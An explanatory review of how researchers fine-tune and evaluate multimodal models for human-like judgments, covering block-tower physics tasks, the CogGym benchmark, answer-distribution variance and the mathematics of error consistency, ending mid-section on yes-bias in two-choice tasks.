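# Fine-tuning multimodal models on human judgments: whether their answers become more human-like, and how that is measured

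## What it means for a model's answers to be human-like

Multimodal models are AI systems that take in images or video as well as text and reply in words. Researchers in cognitive science and machine learning give these models the tasks that psychologists give people, then measure how closely the models' answers match people's. They call this match behavioural alignment, and some studies try to increase it by training the models further on people's answers. Behavioural alignment does not require the answers to be correct.

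A model's answer is human-like when it matches the answer a person gives, even if that answer is wrong. In *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) asked people and models, in the same words, whether block towers would fall, with Yes and No as the only answers. One such tower might have three coloured blocks, with the top one jutting out to one side. If the tower stays up in the physics simulator but a person distrusts the overhang and answers Yes, a model that answers No is accurate but less human-like than one that makes the same mistake as the person.

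Measuring the gap between a model's accuracy and its agreement with people takes many trials, since a coin flip would match a person's answer half the time. For the training set of that experiment, people judged 10,000 pictures of towers two to four blocks high, giving one answer per picture, and their answers matched the physics 63.5% of the time. A model that was always right would therefore agree with these people on 63.5% of the pictures, which is also how accurate a model would be if it copied all their answers. Between these extremes, more accurate models also tend to agree with people more, because two observers who are both usually right will usually agree. Researchers correct for this with error consistency, which measures whether two observers are right and wrong on the same items more often than expected from their accuracies alone.

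A model can predict accurately how block towers will fall but be mediocre at predicting people's judgments about them. One possible reason is that people see the blocks' positions only approximately. Scientific American's *The Video Game Engine in Your Head* describes simulations of falling blocks by Battaglia and colleagues that support this. Given the exact position of every block, the simulation predicted people's judgments reasonably well but far from perfectly. Given only approximate positions, which is roughly what a glance supplies, it predicted the real outcomes less well but people's judgments very well. A person's wrong answer may therefore be a sensible guess from imprecise information. *When it all falls down*, a study of intuitive physics and spatial cognition, kept only towers on which more than 55% of pilot observers agreed with the simulator, to avoid counting a reasonable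 judgment under uncertainty as an error.

A model's answers can also become more accurate and more human-like together. Lerer, Gross and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example*, trained a neural network on simulated towers and their true outcomes, without any human answers. It beat all ten human participants on simulated towers and roughly equalled them on photographs of real ones. On the photographs, its confidence that a tower would fall correlated at 0.69 with the share of people who predicted a fall, while that share correlated at only 0.60 with whether the towers fell. The network had therefore learned some human-like judgment from physics alone, though ten people is a small sample, and Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, pointed out that the approximate simulations matched people's judgments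 more closely than the network did.

### From a picture to a probability

A typical multimodal model has two main parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each into a list of numbers. A language model takes those lists together with the words of the question and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To get an answer to the tower question, the experimenter reads off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and rescales them to add up to one:

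P(Yes) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

If the model assigns a probability of 0.42 to "Yes" and 0.18 to "No", with the rest spread over other tokens, rescaling these two to sum to 1 gives 0.70 and 0.30, and Yes counts as the answer. Keeping the 0.70 allows researchers to compare it with the proportion of people who answered Yes.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs an input x, here the picture and the question, with a target answer y. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, to raise the sum of log P(y | x) over all the examples. Ground-truth fine-tuning and human-judgment fine-tuning can use the same pictures, question and training procedure, but they take y from different sources. Ground-truth fine-tuning uses the objectively correct answer, which is No for the tower above. Human-judgment fine-tuning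 uses the answer a person gave, right or wrong, which in this case is Yes.

The two kinds of target also lead the model to different probabilities. A given tower either falls or stands, so ground-truth training pushes the model towards certainty when the picture gives enough information. Human answers vary, and if seven people in ten expect towers that look a certain way to fall, the objective is highest when the model gives Yes a probability of 0.7, while 0.99 scores much worse. Training on human answers can therefore teach a model how divided people are, provided that the examples show the division.

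Adjusting all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory, so researchers often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). A layer of the model multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), so the layer outputs h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx, where α is a fixed scaling constant and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B, whichever answers serve as targets. B starts at zero, so the model's outputs are unchanged when training begins. At r = 16, the rank in the block-tower experiment, LoRA trains 131,072 weights for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix instead of 16.8 million. On GPT-3, a text model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000.

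### Answers, representations and steps

Answers are the easiest thing to compare, but also the most superficial. Researchers also compare the internal representations behind them, which are the patterns of numbers a model computes from a picture and, in people, the patterns of brain activity or the mental structure that psychologists infer from similarity judgments. These have no common units, so the comparison is indirect. In representational similarity analysis, researchers measure which items have similar representations in the model, then check whether the same items are similar in people's judgments or brain activity.

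Two systems can give the same answers but have different representations. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, compare this to two sorting programs, quicksort and bubblesort, which produce the same ordered list by different procedures. If two systems answer differently, they must differ in their representations or in how they turn representations into answers, but they may differ in both even if they answer alike.

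A model's answers can also fail to reflect information it has encoded. The systems tested in *Pixels to Principles* (2025), including Qwen 2.5 VL and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, struggled to beat chance at telling physically plausible videos from implausible ones, a task on which people reached 80%. Yet on some of the tasks, their vision encoders had retained the relevant information, which then degraded in the language model.

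The third thing to compare is the process that leads to an answer. For people, the evidence includes response times, how long they search before deciding, and whether they switch options after a loss. Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) discuss the proposal to treat the length of that text as the counterpart of response time, so that a harder puzzle should take a person longer and lead a model to write more tokens. They are rightly cautious about it, since a model may write a rationale for an answer that its hidden states already contain, or leave out the factor that drove its choice.

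### Who wants human-like answers

In AI safety, "alignment" usually refers to whether a system's goals and conduct accord with human preferences and values. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, explicitly distinguish this from behavioural alignment. The training methods also differ. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of making assistants more agreeable to their users, relies on people's ratings of a model's outputs, and people may rate an answer highly even if they would never have given it themselves. The two aims can conflict in practice. Binz and colleagues found that the further training that turns raw language models into assistants made them consistently, if slightly, worse at predicting participants' answers in psychology experiments.

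Cognitive scientists want human-like answers because they want models of the mind, which have to make mistakes where people do. They are also the hardest to satisfy. Shah and colleagues argue that a model doesn't explain behaviour just by fitting it closely. It also has to succeed on the contrasts that distinguish one theory from another, and do so better than rival models.

A second group wants models that can stand in for human participants. Binz and colleagues mention simulated patients for training psychiatrists, forecasts of how a population will respond to a policy, and simulated pupils for testing a curriculum. For these purposes, how the model produces its answers matters less, as long as they match people's answers in situations nobody has yet measured. That condition is hard to check, because simulations are most useful where there are no human data.

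Designers also want systems that people can predict, which should be easier when a system represents a task the way people do. Muttenthaler and colleagues give the example of a coffee-making robot. Its user cares about the flavour, the angle of the cup and the distance to obstacles, even if no one has said so. A robot that represents the task differently may misread the user's guidance or do something nobody wanted.

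In many other uses, human-like errors are undesirable. A tool for checking real structures should not share the intuitions of people who are right about toy towers 63% of the time. Shared errors also make a model less useful as a second opinion. If a person and a model are each right in 80% of cases and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 4% of cases. If they make the same mistakes, both are wrong in 20% of cases, and the model adds nothing. For this reason, engineers who combine models into an ensemble look for ones with different representations.

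### The first measurements across physics, causes and minds

Much of the current work on multimodal models builds on *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, by Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025). They tested five models on intuitive physics, causal reasoning and intuitive psychology, which Lake and colleagues had identified as easy for people and hard for neural networks. Three were open models with seven or eight billion parameters each (Fuyu, Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2), and two were much larger (OpenAI's GPT-4V and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus). In each task, the team first asked simple questions about the image, such as its background colour, and then the question from the original psychology experiment. The human answers also came from those experiments, except in the block-tower task, for which the team had 107 new participants judge 100 of the photographs by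 Lerer and colleagues.

On the towers, people were right 65.6% of the time and GPT-4V was slightly above chance. To measure how closely each model matched people, the team regressed people's answers on the model's answers and reported R², roughly the share of the variation in the human answers that the regression accounts for. For comparison, they ran the same regression between individual people and the human average. For each question, the table gives the highest R² among the models whose answers correlated positively with people's.

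| Task and question | Best model | Its R² with people | R² of individuals with the human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographed towers: stable or not? | GPT-4V | 0.066 | 0.354 |
| Block stacks: how responsible is this block for the others' stability? | GPT-4V | 0.027 | 0.268 |
| Colliding balls: did ball B go through the gate? | Fuyu | 0.067 | 0.556 |
| Colliding balls: would it have done so without ball A? | Fuyu | 0.185 | 0.698 |
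| Two agents on a grid: did one help or hinder the other? | Otter | 0.038 | 0.858 |
| Two agents on a grid: would the other have succeeded alone? | Claude 3 Opus | 0.032 | 0.688 |

The restriction on direction matters because squaring removes the sign. Otter's R² on the last question was 0.161, well above the figure in the table, but its answers tended to go in the opposite direction from people's. On the responsibility question, each model except GPT-4V gave every picture the same rating. In a further task, which asked models to infer the costs of terrain and the value of packages from an astronaut's route, no model's R² exceeded 0.110.

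Schulze Buschoff and colleagues asked whether multimodal models think like people, and answered "No", or more optimistically "Not quite". Part of the mismatch came from poor visual perception. When asked to count the blocks in a stack, the best model was off by more than one on average, and a model that miscounts the blocks is unlikely to reason about them as a person does. Small changes to the wording of a prompt also changed the models' answers.

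These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are long out of date, but the photographs are still difficult for small open models. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026), versions of the newer Qwen3-VL-8B trained on the stability of simulated towers were 94% to 97% accurate on new towers of the same kind, but only about 60% accurate on real towers. The score on real towers is not far below the human score, but it doesn't show whether the models and people misjudge the same towers.

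The 2025 study used every model without further training. It suggested fine-tuning multimodal models on human data to see whether their reasoning improved more generally. Several of the same researchers did so that year, using the towers in the grey room.

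## Giving people and models the same task

To tell whether fine-tuning makes a model's judgments more human-like, researchers first need to measure how human-like they were beforehand. This requires giving people and the model the same task, which is awkward because psychology experiments run as web pages or laboratory software, while a model takes a prompt. If the two versions of the task differ, the answers may differ for that reason, even if people and the model judge alike.

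In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem for images and video as well as text. They converted 258 experiments from 100 published papers into one format and gave them to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. The experiments concern everyday reasoning about causes, physical events, other people's minds, moral blame and the meaning of what people say. Many of the questions have no correct answer, so a model's answers to them can only be scored on how closely they match people's.

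### One specification for both

CogGym stores each experiment as data files containing the instructions, the pictures or clips, the questions and answer options, and the original participants' answers. Software turns these files into a web page for people and a prompt for models. For example, people might see a picture, the question "How much did the ball cause the machine to turn on?" and a slider from 0 to 100. The model gets the same picture and question, with the ends of the scale described in words, and returns a number. AI agents draft each conversion and a researcher compares it with the original, which takes about an hour per experiment. The team also asked the researchers behind the original experiments whether any changes in presentation could affect participants' behavior.

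Such care is necessary because the order of the options and the response format can change a model's answers, as can the wording of the prompt, according to evidence reviewed in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026). The wording cannot always be identical for people and models, though. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022) kept the human instructions almost intact but replaced "Please answer as quickly as possible", which means little to a model, with a list of the answer options.

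The tasks also differ somewhat in CogGym, where a person works through a whole session and may learn from earlier trials, while the model gets a separate prompt for every trial. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) addressed this by recruiting a new participant for every instance. Fernandez (2025), in *CogArena*, instead changed the model's task by having AI agents do the experiments in a web browser, as human participants do. That is closer to the human situation, but an agent can then fail because it handles the page badly.

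Guessing what people would do is also risky. An earlier study found that language models perform about equally well with sensible, misleading and irrelevant instructions, and took this as a sign that they don't use instructions as people do. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) repeated the experiment with people, and warned that researchers' intuitions about how people behave on such tasks are often wrong.

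### How many people and how many runs

Suppose 70% of a population would expect a certain tower to fall. If n people judge it, the standard error of the observed share is √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), or about 14 percentage points for ten people and 5 for a hundred. A model could therefore miss the share observed among ten people by 14 points and still match the population share. The 10,000 training towers have only one answer each, so they can't show how divided people are over any single tower.

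For this reason, Wu and colleagues estimated human reliability only where each judgment had at least ten individual answers, which left 179 of the 258 experiments. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) recommends a similar check for experiments that measure an intervention's effect. Before running a model, researchers should work out whether a simulation with no effect would pass as equivalent to the human result. If the human estimate is too imprecise to rule that out, a match is weak evidence that the model reproduces the human effect.

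Models also need to be asked each question several times, because commercial models can change their answers between runs even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. In *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used two-choice questions about invented words, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three runs on only 32% to 36% of items under the basic prompt, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. That study took the majority answer from the three runs. CogGym ran each trial ten times and averaged the results. A check with Gemma 4 26B suggests that ten runs are enough for this purpose, since its R² on text was 0.49 with five runs and 0.48 with fifty.

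A model can answer consistently without answering as people do. Mehmood, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data*, gave six models the same pairs of images that 20 observers had compared, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, and its answers about overall quality changed on just over 1% of trials. GPT-5.2's answers changed more often, but its ranking of the images' overall quality was closer to the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.86. There were only seven kinds of image to rank, so the ordering of the models by agreement with people is tentative.

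### Why sampled answers vary too little

Researchers can get a model's distribution of answers from the probabilities it assigns to the answer tokens, as with Yes and No for the towers. They can also ask the question repeatedly and count the answers, or ask the model to state a distribution, such as "70% Yes, 30% No".

These methods can give very different results. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) showed this with a biased coin in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They told a model the chance of heads and asked it to simulate a flip, but its token probabilities for heads and tails were badly off. The model did much better when it wrote out 30 flips in a row or simply stated the probabilities. On opinion questions, they scored the distance between the model's answers and people's from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). GPT-4's distance was 0.550 using token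 probabilities, 0.278 using a written sequence of 30 answers and 0.229 using a stated distribution. Dividing the probability equally among the options would have scored 0.363, which is better than GPT-4's token probabilities.

CogGym similarly found that repeated runs of the same model gave less varied answers than people did. At temperature 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, GPT-5.2 produced 72% of the variability found among people, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38% and Claude Opus 10%. In one task, participants saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 from an unknown program and judged whether 41 was likely to come next. Two of 11 people said yes, while the three strongest models said yes in every run, reasoning that all the numbers are odd.

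The likely cause is the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, a text benchmark of 20 datasets of human answers, explain this with two versions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Pretraining fits a model q to human text p by minimising

D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

Each answer is weighted by how often people give it, so the loss is large if the model assigns very little probability to an answer that people give. Reinforcement learning from human feedback in effect minimises D(q‖σ) = Σ q log(q/σ), where σ is a distribution that favours highly rated answers. This sum weights each answer by how often the model gives it. Answers the model never gives add nothing to the sum, so the model can do well by giving the same answer nearly every time.

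The data fit this account. Across 13 pairs of raw and instruction-tuned models, tuning improved the match with human answers by up to 40 points on a 100-point scale for questions where people agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and on the most divisive questions the tuned models did worse than the raw ones. Tuning also makes models better at following an experiment's instructions.

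To address this, Wu and colleagues asked each model to estimate how a group of participants would answer, and compared that estimate with the real distribution. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this cut the median divergence from human answers from 0.29 to 0.11 on text, from 0.29 to 0.14 on images and from 0.34 to 0.23 on video. But it also changed the task from answering ten times as a participant to predicting how participants would answer. CogGym's R² comes from the repeated answers and its divergence scores from the predictions, so a good divergence score doesn't mean that the model's own answers vary like those of a group of people.

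Newer models still have the problem, at least on text. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (November 2026) simulated participants in 15 social science studies with three frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5. In one study, all three gave identical answers within each experimental condition. Such low variation distorts effect sizes, because Cohen's d divides the difference between two conditions by the spread within them. If two groups of people differ by 5 points with a standard deviation of 20, d is 0.25. If a model reproduces the 5-point difference but with a standard deviation of 5, d is 1. The average error in d was 0.80 for Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller model, and between 1.25 and 3.90 for the frontier models.

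### Where the models stood

Of the 50 models in CogGym, 49 had not been fine-tuned on human judgments. Gemini 3.1 Pro performed best in all three formats. In the table below, human reliability is an estimate of how well one group of participants' average answers would predict another group's.

| R² with people's average answers | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
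| Average over models | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, all experiments | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 179 experiments with enough individual answers | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Human reliability | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The video score of 0.43 should be read with caution. The reliability estimates come from the smaller set of experiments, where Gemini scored only 0.23. If it answered all 85 video experiments, it would have to average about 0.97 on the 23 outside that set to reach 0.43 overall, which is hard to believe for a model whose video scores mostly lie between 0 and 0.3. Also, only Gemini and Qwen models have video scores. The best divergence between a model's spread of answers and the participants' on video was 0.25, barely better than the 0.29 for a uniform guess and far from the 0.07 between two halves of the participants.

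Physical reasoning, the subject of the block-tower experiments, was the weakest topic, with Gemini's R² averaging 0.33 on images and 0.24 on video. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because physical reasoning tasks often show continuous, complicated scenes, whereas experiments on other topics more often use still images or simple grids. Perception is clearly part of the difficulty. In one experiment, people saw an object draped in cloth and had to say which of two uncovered objects it was. Of 29 people, 97% correctly chose a bicycle, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 chose a table on every run. Gemini's explanation cited a flat top and four legs.

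Larger models matched people better. Among models with published weights, the correlation between R² and the logarithm of the number of weights was 0.81 on text and on video, and about 0.75 on images. Newer models also did better, but mostly because they tend to be larger. Once the team controlled for size, release date made no significant difference on text or images, and each later year of release added only 0.026 to R² on video. This analysis leaves out the leading commercial models, whose sizes are secret.

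The fiftieth model was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on participants' answers in psychology experiments. It scored 0.42 on text, while the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.48. The gap may partly reflect that Centaur was trained from the base model and never had the assistant training that helps with unfamiliar instructions. Still, the result is an early sign that training on human answers doesn't guarantee a better match on other experiments.

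Headline figures also depend on the choice of experiments and scoring. An undated *CogGym* project page, apparently from an earlier stage, describes 320 experiments and 35 models. Most of the models had an R² between 0.23 and 0.33, and the page concludes that progress had "largely stagnated". The September paper reports a clear upward trend, though much slower than the same models' gains in mathematics and coding.

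### Checking that the gap is real

A low R² could come from noisy human data or from a mistake in converting the experiment. To check for these problems, Wu and colleagues drew 15 experiments at random and had 521 new participants do the CogGym versions. Close agreement with the original participants would suggest that the conversion had preserved the task. The new participants' average answers matched the original ones with a mean R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

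These averages combine very different results. On two of the five video experiments, the new participants scored 0.92 and 0.82, while Gemini scored 0.21 and 0.15. On three of the 15 experiments, Gemini predicted the original answers slightly better than the new participants did, including one video experiment where it scored 0.90 and they scored 0.81. The replication is strong evidence that the gap is real on the experiments it covered, but it doesn't show whether the other 243 were converted properly.

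Conversely, models may do well because they were trained on the studies themselves. Wu and colleagues removed the identifying details from 175 text and image experiments and asked models to name each paper from memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of them (17%) and Claude Opus 4.7 for five. How close a model came to the right title did not significantly predict how well it matched people (the correlation was 0.11 for Gemini). This is reassuring but indirect evidence, because a model may be able to reproduce a study's title without having learned its data, or may have learned the findings without being able to reproduce the title. The test also did not include video.

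### Are more accurate models less human-like?

Models could also differ from people because they are better at the tasks. CogGym offers limited evidence against this. Only 11 of its experiments had published accuracy scores. In those experiments, people averaged 0.79 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.73, a difference that could be due to chance. The better Gemini did relative to people on an experiment, the more closely its answers matched theirs (r = 0.72, 95% interval 0.19 to 0.93).

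Athreya and Malladi (2026) seem to report the opposite in *More Accurate, Less Human*. They tested how 45 models group what they see, using four tasks with stimuli or human benchmarks from earlier studies. Only one task allows a direct test of the question. In it, models identify each of 80 filled black silhouettes as one of 16 kinds of object, a task ten people had already done. Athreya and Malladi scored each model's accuracy and its error consistency with those people. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four were as consistent with the people as the people were with each other.

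| Silhouettes | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| Ten observers | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

The title overstates the result, since accuracy and error consistency had a weak positive rank correlation (0.38) across all 45 models. The study does show that accuracy is a poor guide to human-likeness, especially among the more accurate models. In the published scores, error consistency averaged 0.28 for the 11 models below human accuracy and 0.40 for the 34 above it. Among those 34, the correlation between accuracy and error consistency was only about 0.05. With 80 images, each accuracy score is uncertain by roughly nine percentage points, so the study could have missed a modest relation in either direction.

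The two studies also make different comparisons, so they conflict less than they seem to. CogGym compared one model's results across experiments and found that its answers were closer to people's on the tasks it did better, while Athreya and Malladi compared many models on one task. R², unlike error consistency, also doesn't remove the agreement that comes from people and models both being right.

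Research on reading suggests how these results fit together. People read predictable words faster, so a language model's word probabilities can be used to predict reading times. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, show that as models get better at predicting the next word, their fit to reading times first improves and then declines. They attribute the decline to superhuman memory. A model trained on 15 trillion words easily predicts "Tupelo" at the end of a sentence about Elvis Presley's birthplace, but many readers would not expect it. Models also retain access to every earlier word of a text, and some studies found that limiting this access improved the fit.

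On this view, greater accuracy makes a model more human-like until it reaches human level, after which further gains may have no effect or make it less human-like. Gemini was slightly less accurate than people on CogGym's 11 experiments, where accuracy and fit rose together. Most models were more accurate than people on silhouettes, where fit did not change with accuracy. Today's language models are far more accurate than people at predicting words, and there fit falls as accuracy rises. Results on scene descriptions match the pattern expected below human level. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026), model descriptions without errors had an average similarity of 0.71 to human ones, while those that missed, misidentified or invented objects scored about 0.4.

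The curve is still a conjecture for vision, since no single study here follows models from well below to well above human accuracy on the same visual task. It also doesn't cover every case. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested how well people and models understand deliberately obscured code. Among its small models, the most accurate was not the one that best tracked which tasks people found hard. On SimBench, how well models matched people correlated at 0.94 with their scores on a test of broad knowledge and reasoning but only 0.48 with their scores in competition mathematics, and extra reasoning time brought no meaningful benefit. Knowing a lot about people seems to help a model predict their answers, but working out the best answer may not help.

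If a model starts out less accurate than people, fine-tuning it on correct answers alone could bring its answers closer to theirs. To show that human answers have a special benefit, researchers therefore need to train a second copy of the model on the correct answers and compare the two.

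## Scoring right-or-wrong answers with error consistency

Comparing the two copies requires a score that isn't simply higher for the more accurate one. Accuracy measures how many errors a model makes but not which towers it gets wrong, so two models can each judge 75% of towers correctly and make their mistakes on entirely different towers. David Green, who studied hearing, argued in 1964 that a theory of perception should predict people's responses to individual stimuli, and that accuracy would become a poor test as theories improved.

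Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, turned this idea into error consistency, the score that most work comparing models with people now uses. They took Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to measure how far two raters agree, and applied it to whether each observer's answer is right or wrong.

### From agreement to a score

Suppose a person and a model judge the same 100 towers. The person is right about 63 and the model about 75.

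| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 54 | 9 | 63 |
| Person wrong | 21 | 16 | 37 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

They are both right on 54 towers and both wrong on 16, so their observed agreement is 0.70. Much of this would happen even if their errors had nothing to do with each other. Two independent observers with these accuracies would both be right on 0.63 × 0.75 = 0.4725 of the towers and both wrong on 0.37 × 0.25 = 0.0925. Adding the two gives a chance agreement of 0.565. Error consistency is the agreement above chance, divided by the most that there could be above chance:

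κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.565) / (1 − 0.565) = 0.31

A score of 0 means the two observers' errors coincide no more often than expected from their accuracies. A score of 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same items, and a negative score means they tend to fail on different items.

Athreya and Malladi show that the numerator equals twice the covariance between whether the model is right on an item and whether the person is. Error consistency therefore measures whether the model and the person tend to get the same items right and wrong, whatever the reason. Suppose half the towers are easy and both observers get 95% of them right, while the other half are hard and both get 55% right. Even if their errors are independent within each half, they agree on 70.5% of all the towers, compared with the 62.5% expected from their overall accuracy of 75%. The score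 is 0.21 only because both make more errors on the hard towers.

For this reason it helps to compute the score separately at each level of difficulty. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* with Model-VS-Human, a set of distorted photographs that people and models had sorted into 16 categories. They grouped the distortions by how much each one reduced human accuracy. Under the most severe distortions, people were guessing and hardly agreed with each other about which images were hard, so a model's score there means little. Two families of image classifiers also switched order between the milder and the stronger distortions, which an average over all the images would have hidden.

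### Unequal accuracies cap the score

The model in the example is right on 12 more towers than the person, so they must differ on at least 12. Their agreement can't exceed 0.88, and the highest possible score is (0.88 − 0.565) / 0.435, or about 0.72. Geirhos and colleagues give the general limit on agreement as one minus the difference between the accuracies. Putting that into the formula gives the highest possible score for a less accurate observer with accuracy p and a more accurate one with accuracy q:

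κ_max = 2p(1 − q) / (p + q − 2pq)

The highest possible score is 1 when the two observers' accuracies, p and q, are equal. A perfect observer (q = 1) scores 0 against one who makes mistakes, because observed and chance agreement both equal the other observer's accuracy. If both are perfect, the score is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

The cap can distort a comparison between the two kinds of fine-tuning. Suppose people are right 63% of the time, training on correct answers takes one copy of a model to 90%, and training on human answers takes another copy to 65%. The first copy's error consistency with people can be at most 0.32, while the second's can reach 0.96. A higher score for the second copy might come mostly from its lower accuracy. That difference in behaviour is real, but researchers could have seen it from the accuracies alone.

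It also affects how to read the first results, in which Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with sixteen convolutional neural networks, then the standard type of image classifier. The hardest images for the networks combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, with the shape as the correct answer. On these images, error consistency between people averaged 0.33. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 0.07 with people, and AlexNet, from 2012, scored 0.08. The networks agreed much more with one another. CORnet-S, which its developers had presented as the best model of part of the primate visual system, scored 0.71 with ResNet-50 and 0.07 with people.

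Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very probably used different strategies. But comparing 0.07 with 0.33 exaggerates the evidence for this, because people were right about 78% of the time on these images and ResNet-50 only 18%, which caps the error consistency between them at about 0.12. The low accuracy is itself good evidence of a different strategy, since the networks mostly relied on texture, but the low error consistency adds little.

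The same caution applies to Geirhos and colleagues' tests of networks trained on pictures with altered textures. As the share of decisions based on shape rose from about 21% to 81%, error consistency with people rose from 0.07 to 0.20. Choosing the shape more often also made the networks more accurate on the test images, so the training probably raised the cap as well as the score.

Scores have risen since. *LAION-C* (2025) found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people on a newer set of distorted images. On silhouettes, the best multimodal models are now as consistent with people as people are with each other.

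### The score as a share of copied answers

A score of 0.31 is hard to interpret by itself. To give it a meaning, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, imagine that a second observer copies whether the first was right or wrong on a share s of the items. On the rest, the second observer is right or wrong at random, with the same accuracy as the first.

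The copied items always agree, and the others agree at the chance rate e. Observed agreement is therefore s + (1 − s)e, and the score is

κ = (s + (1 − s)e − e) / (1 − e) = s(1 − e) / (1 − e) = s

When a model and a person are equally accurate, error consistency can be interpreted as the share of answers the model copied from the person. A score of 0.3 is what the model would get by copying the person on 30% of items and answering independently on the rest. Two observers can also get that score without copying, if they find the same items confusing.

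Klein and colleagues show that when the two observers have different accuracies, the score equals the copied share multiplied by 2p(1 − p) / (1 − e), where p is the accuracy of the observer being copied and e is again chance agreement. The copied share that a score implies therefore depends on which observer is assumed to copy the other. In the tower example, the model's score of 0.31 corresponds to copying 29% of the person's answers. If the person copied from the model instead, the same score would correspond to 36%.

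The factor is 1 when the observer being copied is right on half the items. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend choosing items that people get right half the time, so that the score equals the copied share whatever the model's accuracy. The score then needs no correction, but the copied share is still capped. A model that is right 90% of the time can copy at most 20% of such a person's answers, because half of the copied answers are wrong and they account for all of the model's errors. The recommendation also suits tasks with many options better than yes-or-no questions, where people who are right half the time may be guessing.

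### When the wrong answers differ

Error consistency counts two observers as agreeing when both are wrong, even if they gave different wrong answers. If a person calls a silhouetted bear a dog and a model calls it a truck, that counts as agreement. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are always the same, so this problem arises only with more options.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, address this with a score called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which they designed to compare language models. It counts two observers as agreeing only when they choose the same option. It can also calculate agreement from two models' probabilities, by multiplying the probabilities they give each option and adding up the products. To calculate chance agreement, it assumes that independent observers spread their wrong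 answers evenly over the wrong options.

Error consistency and CAPA can differ widely. Suppose two observers are each right on 60% of four-option questions and miss the same 40%, but choose among the wrong options at random. Their error consistency is 1, the maximum, while their CAPA is about 0.55. The two scores are identical on two-option questions if each observer gives one answer per question.

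*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) introduced misclassification agreement, which takes only the items that both observers got wrong and computes kappa on the answers they chose. It can distinguish two models that fail on the same images as people but give different wrong answers. Accurate observers share few errors, so there may be little data to compute it from. Xu and colleagues found it uninformative on undistorted images for this reason. They used it alongside error consistency, and no model approached the agreement among people across the whole range of difficulty.

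### When both observers tend to say yes

Yes-or-no tasks have a different problem, which neither of these scores solves. Suppose half the towers in a test fall. Without looking at the pictures, a person answers at random, saying "yes, it will fall" for 80% of the towers. A model does the same.

Both say Yes on 64% of the towers (0.8 × 0.8) and No on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree on 68%. Each is right half the time, so the chance agreement based on their accuracies is 50%. Their error consistency is (0.68 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.36. This is higher than the score in the first example, even though the two share only a tendency to say Yes.

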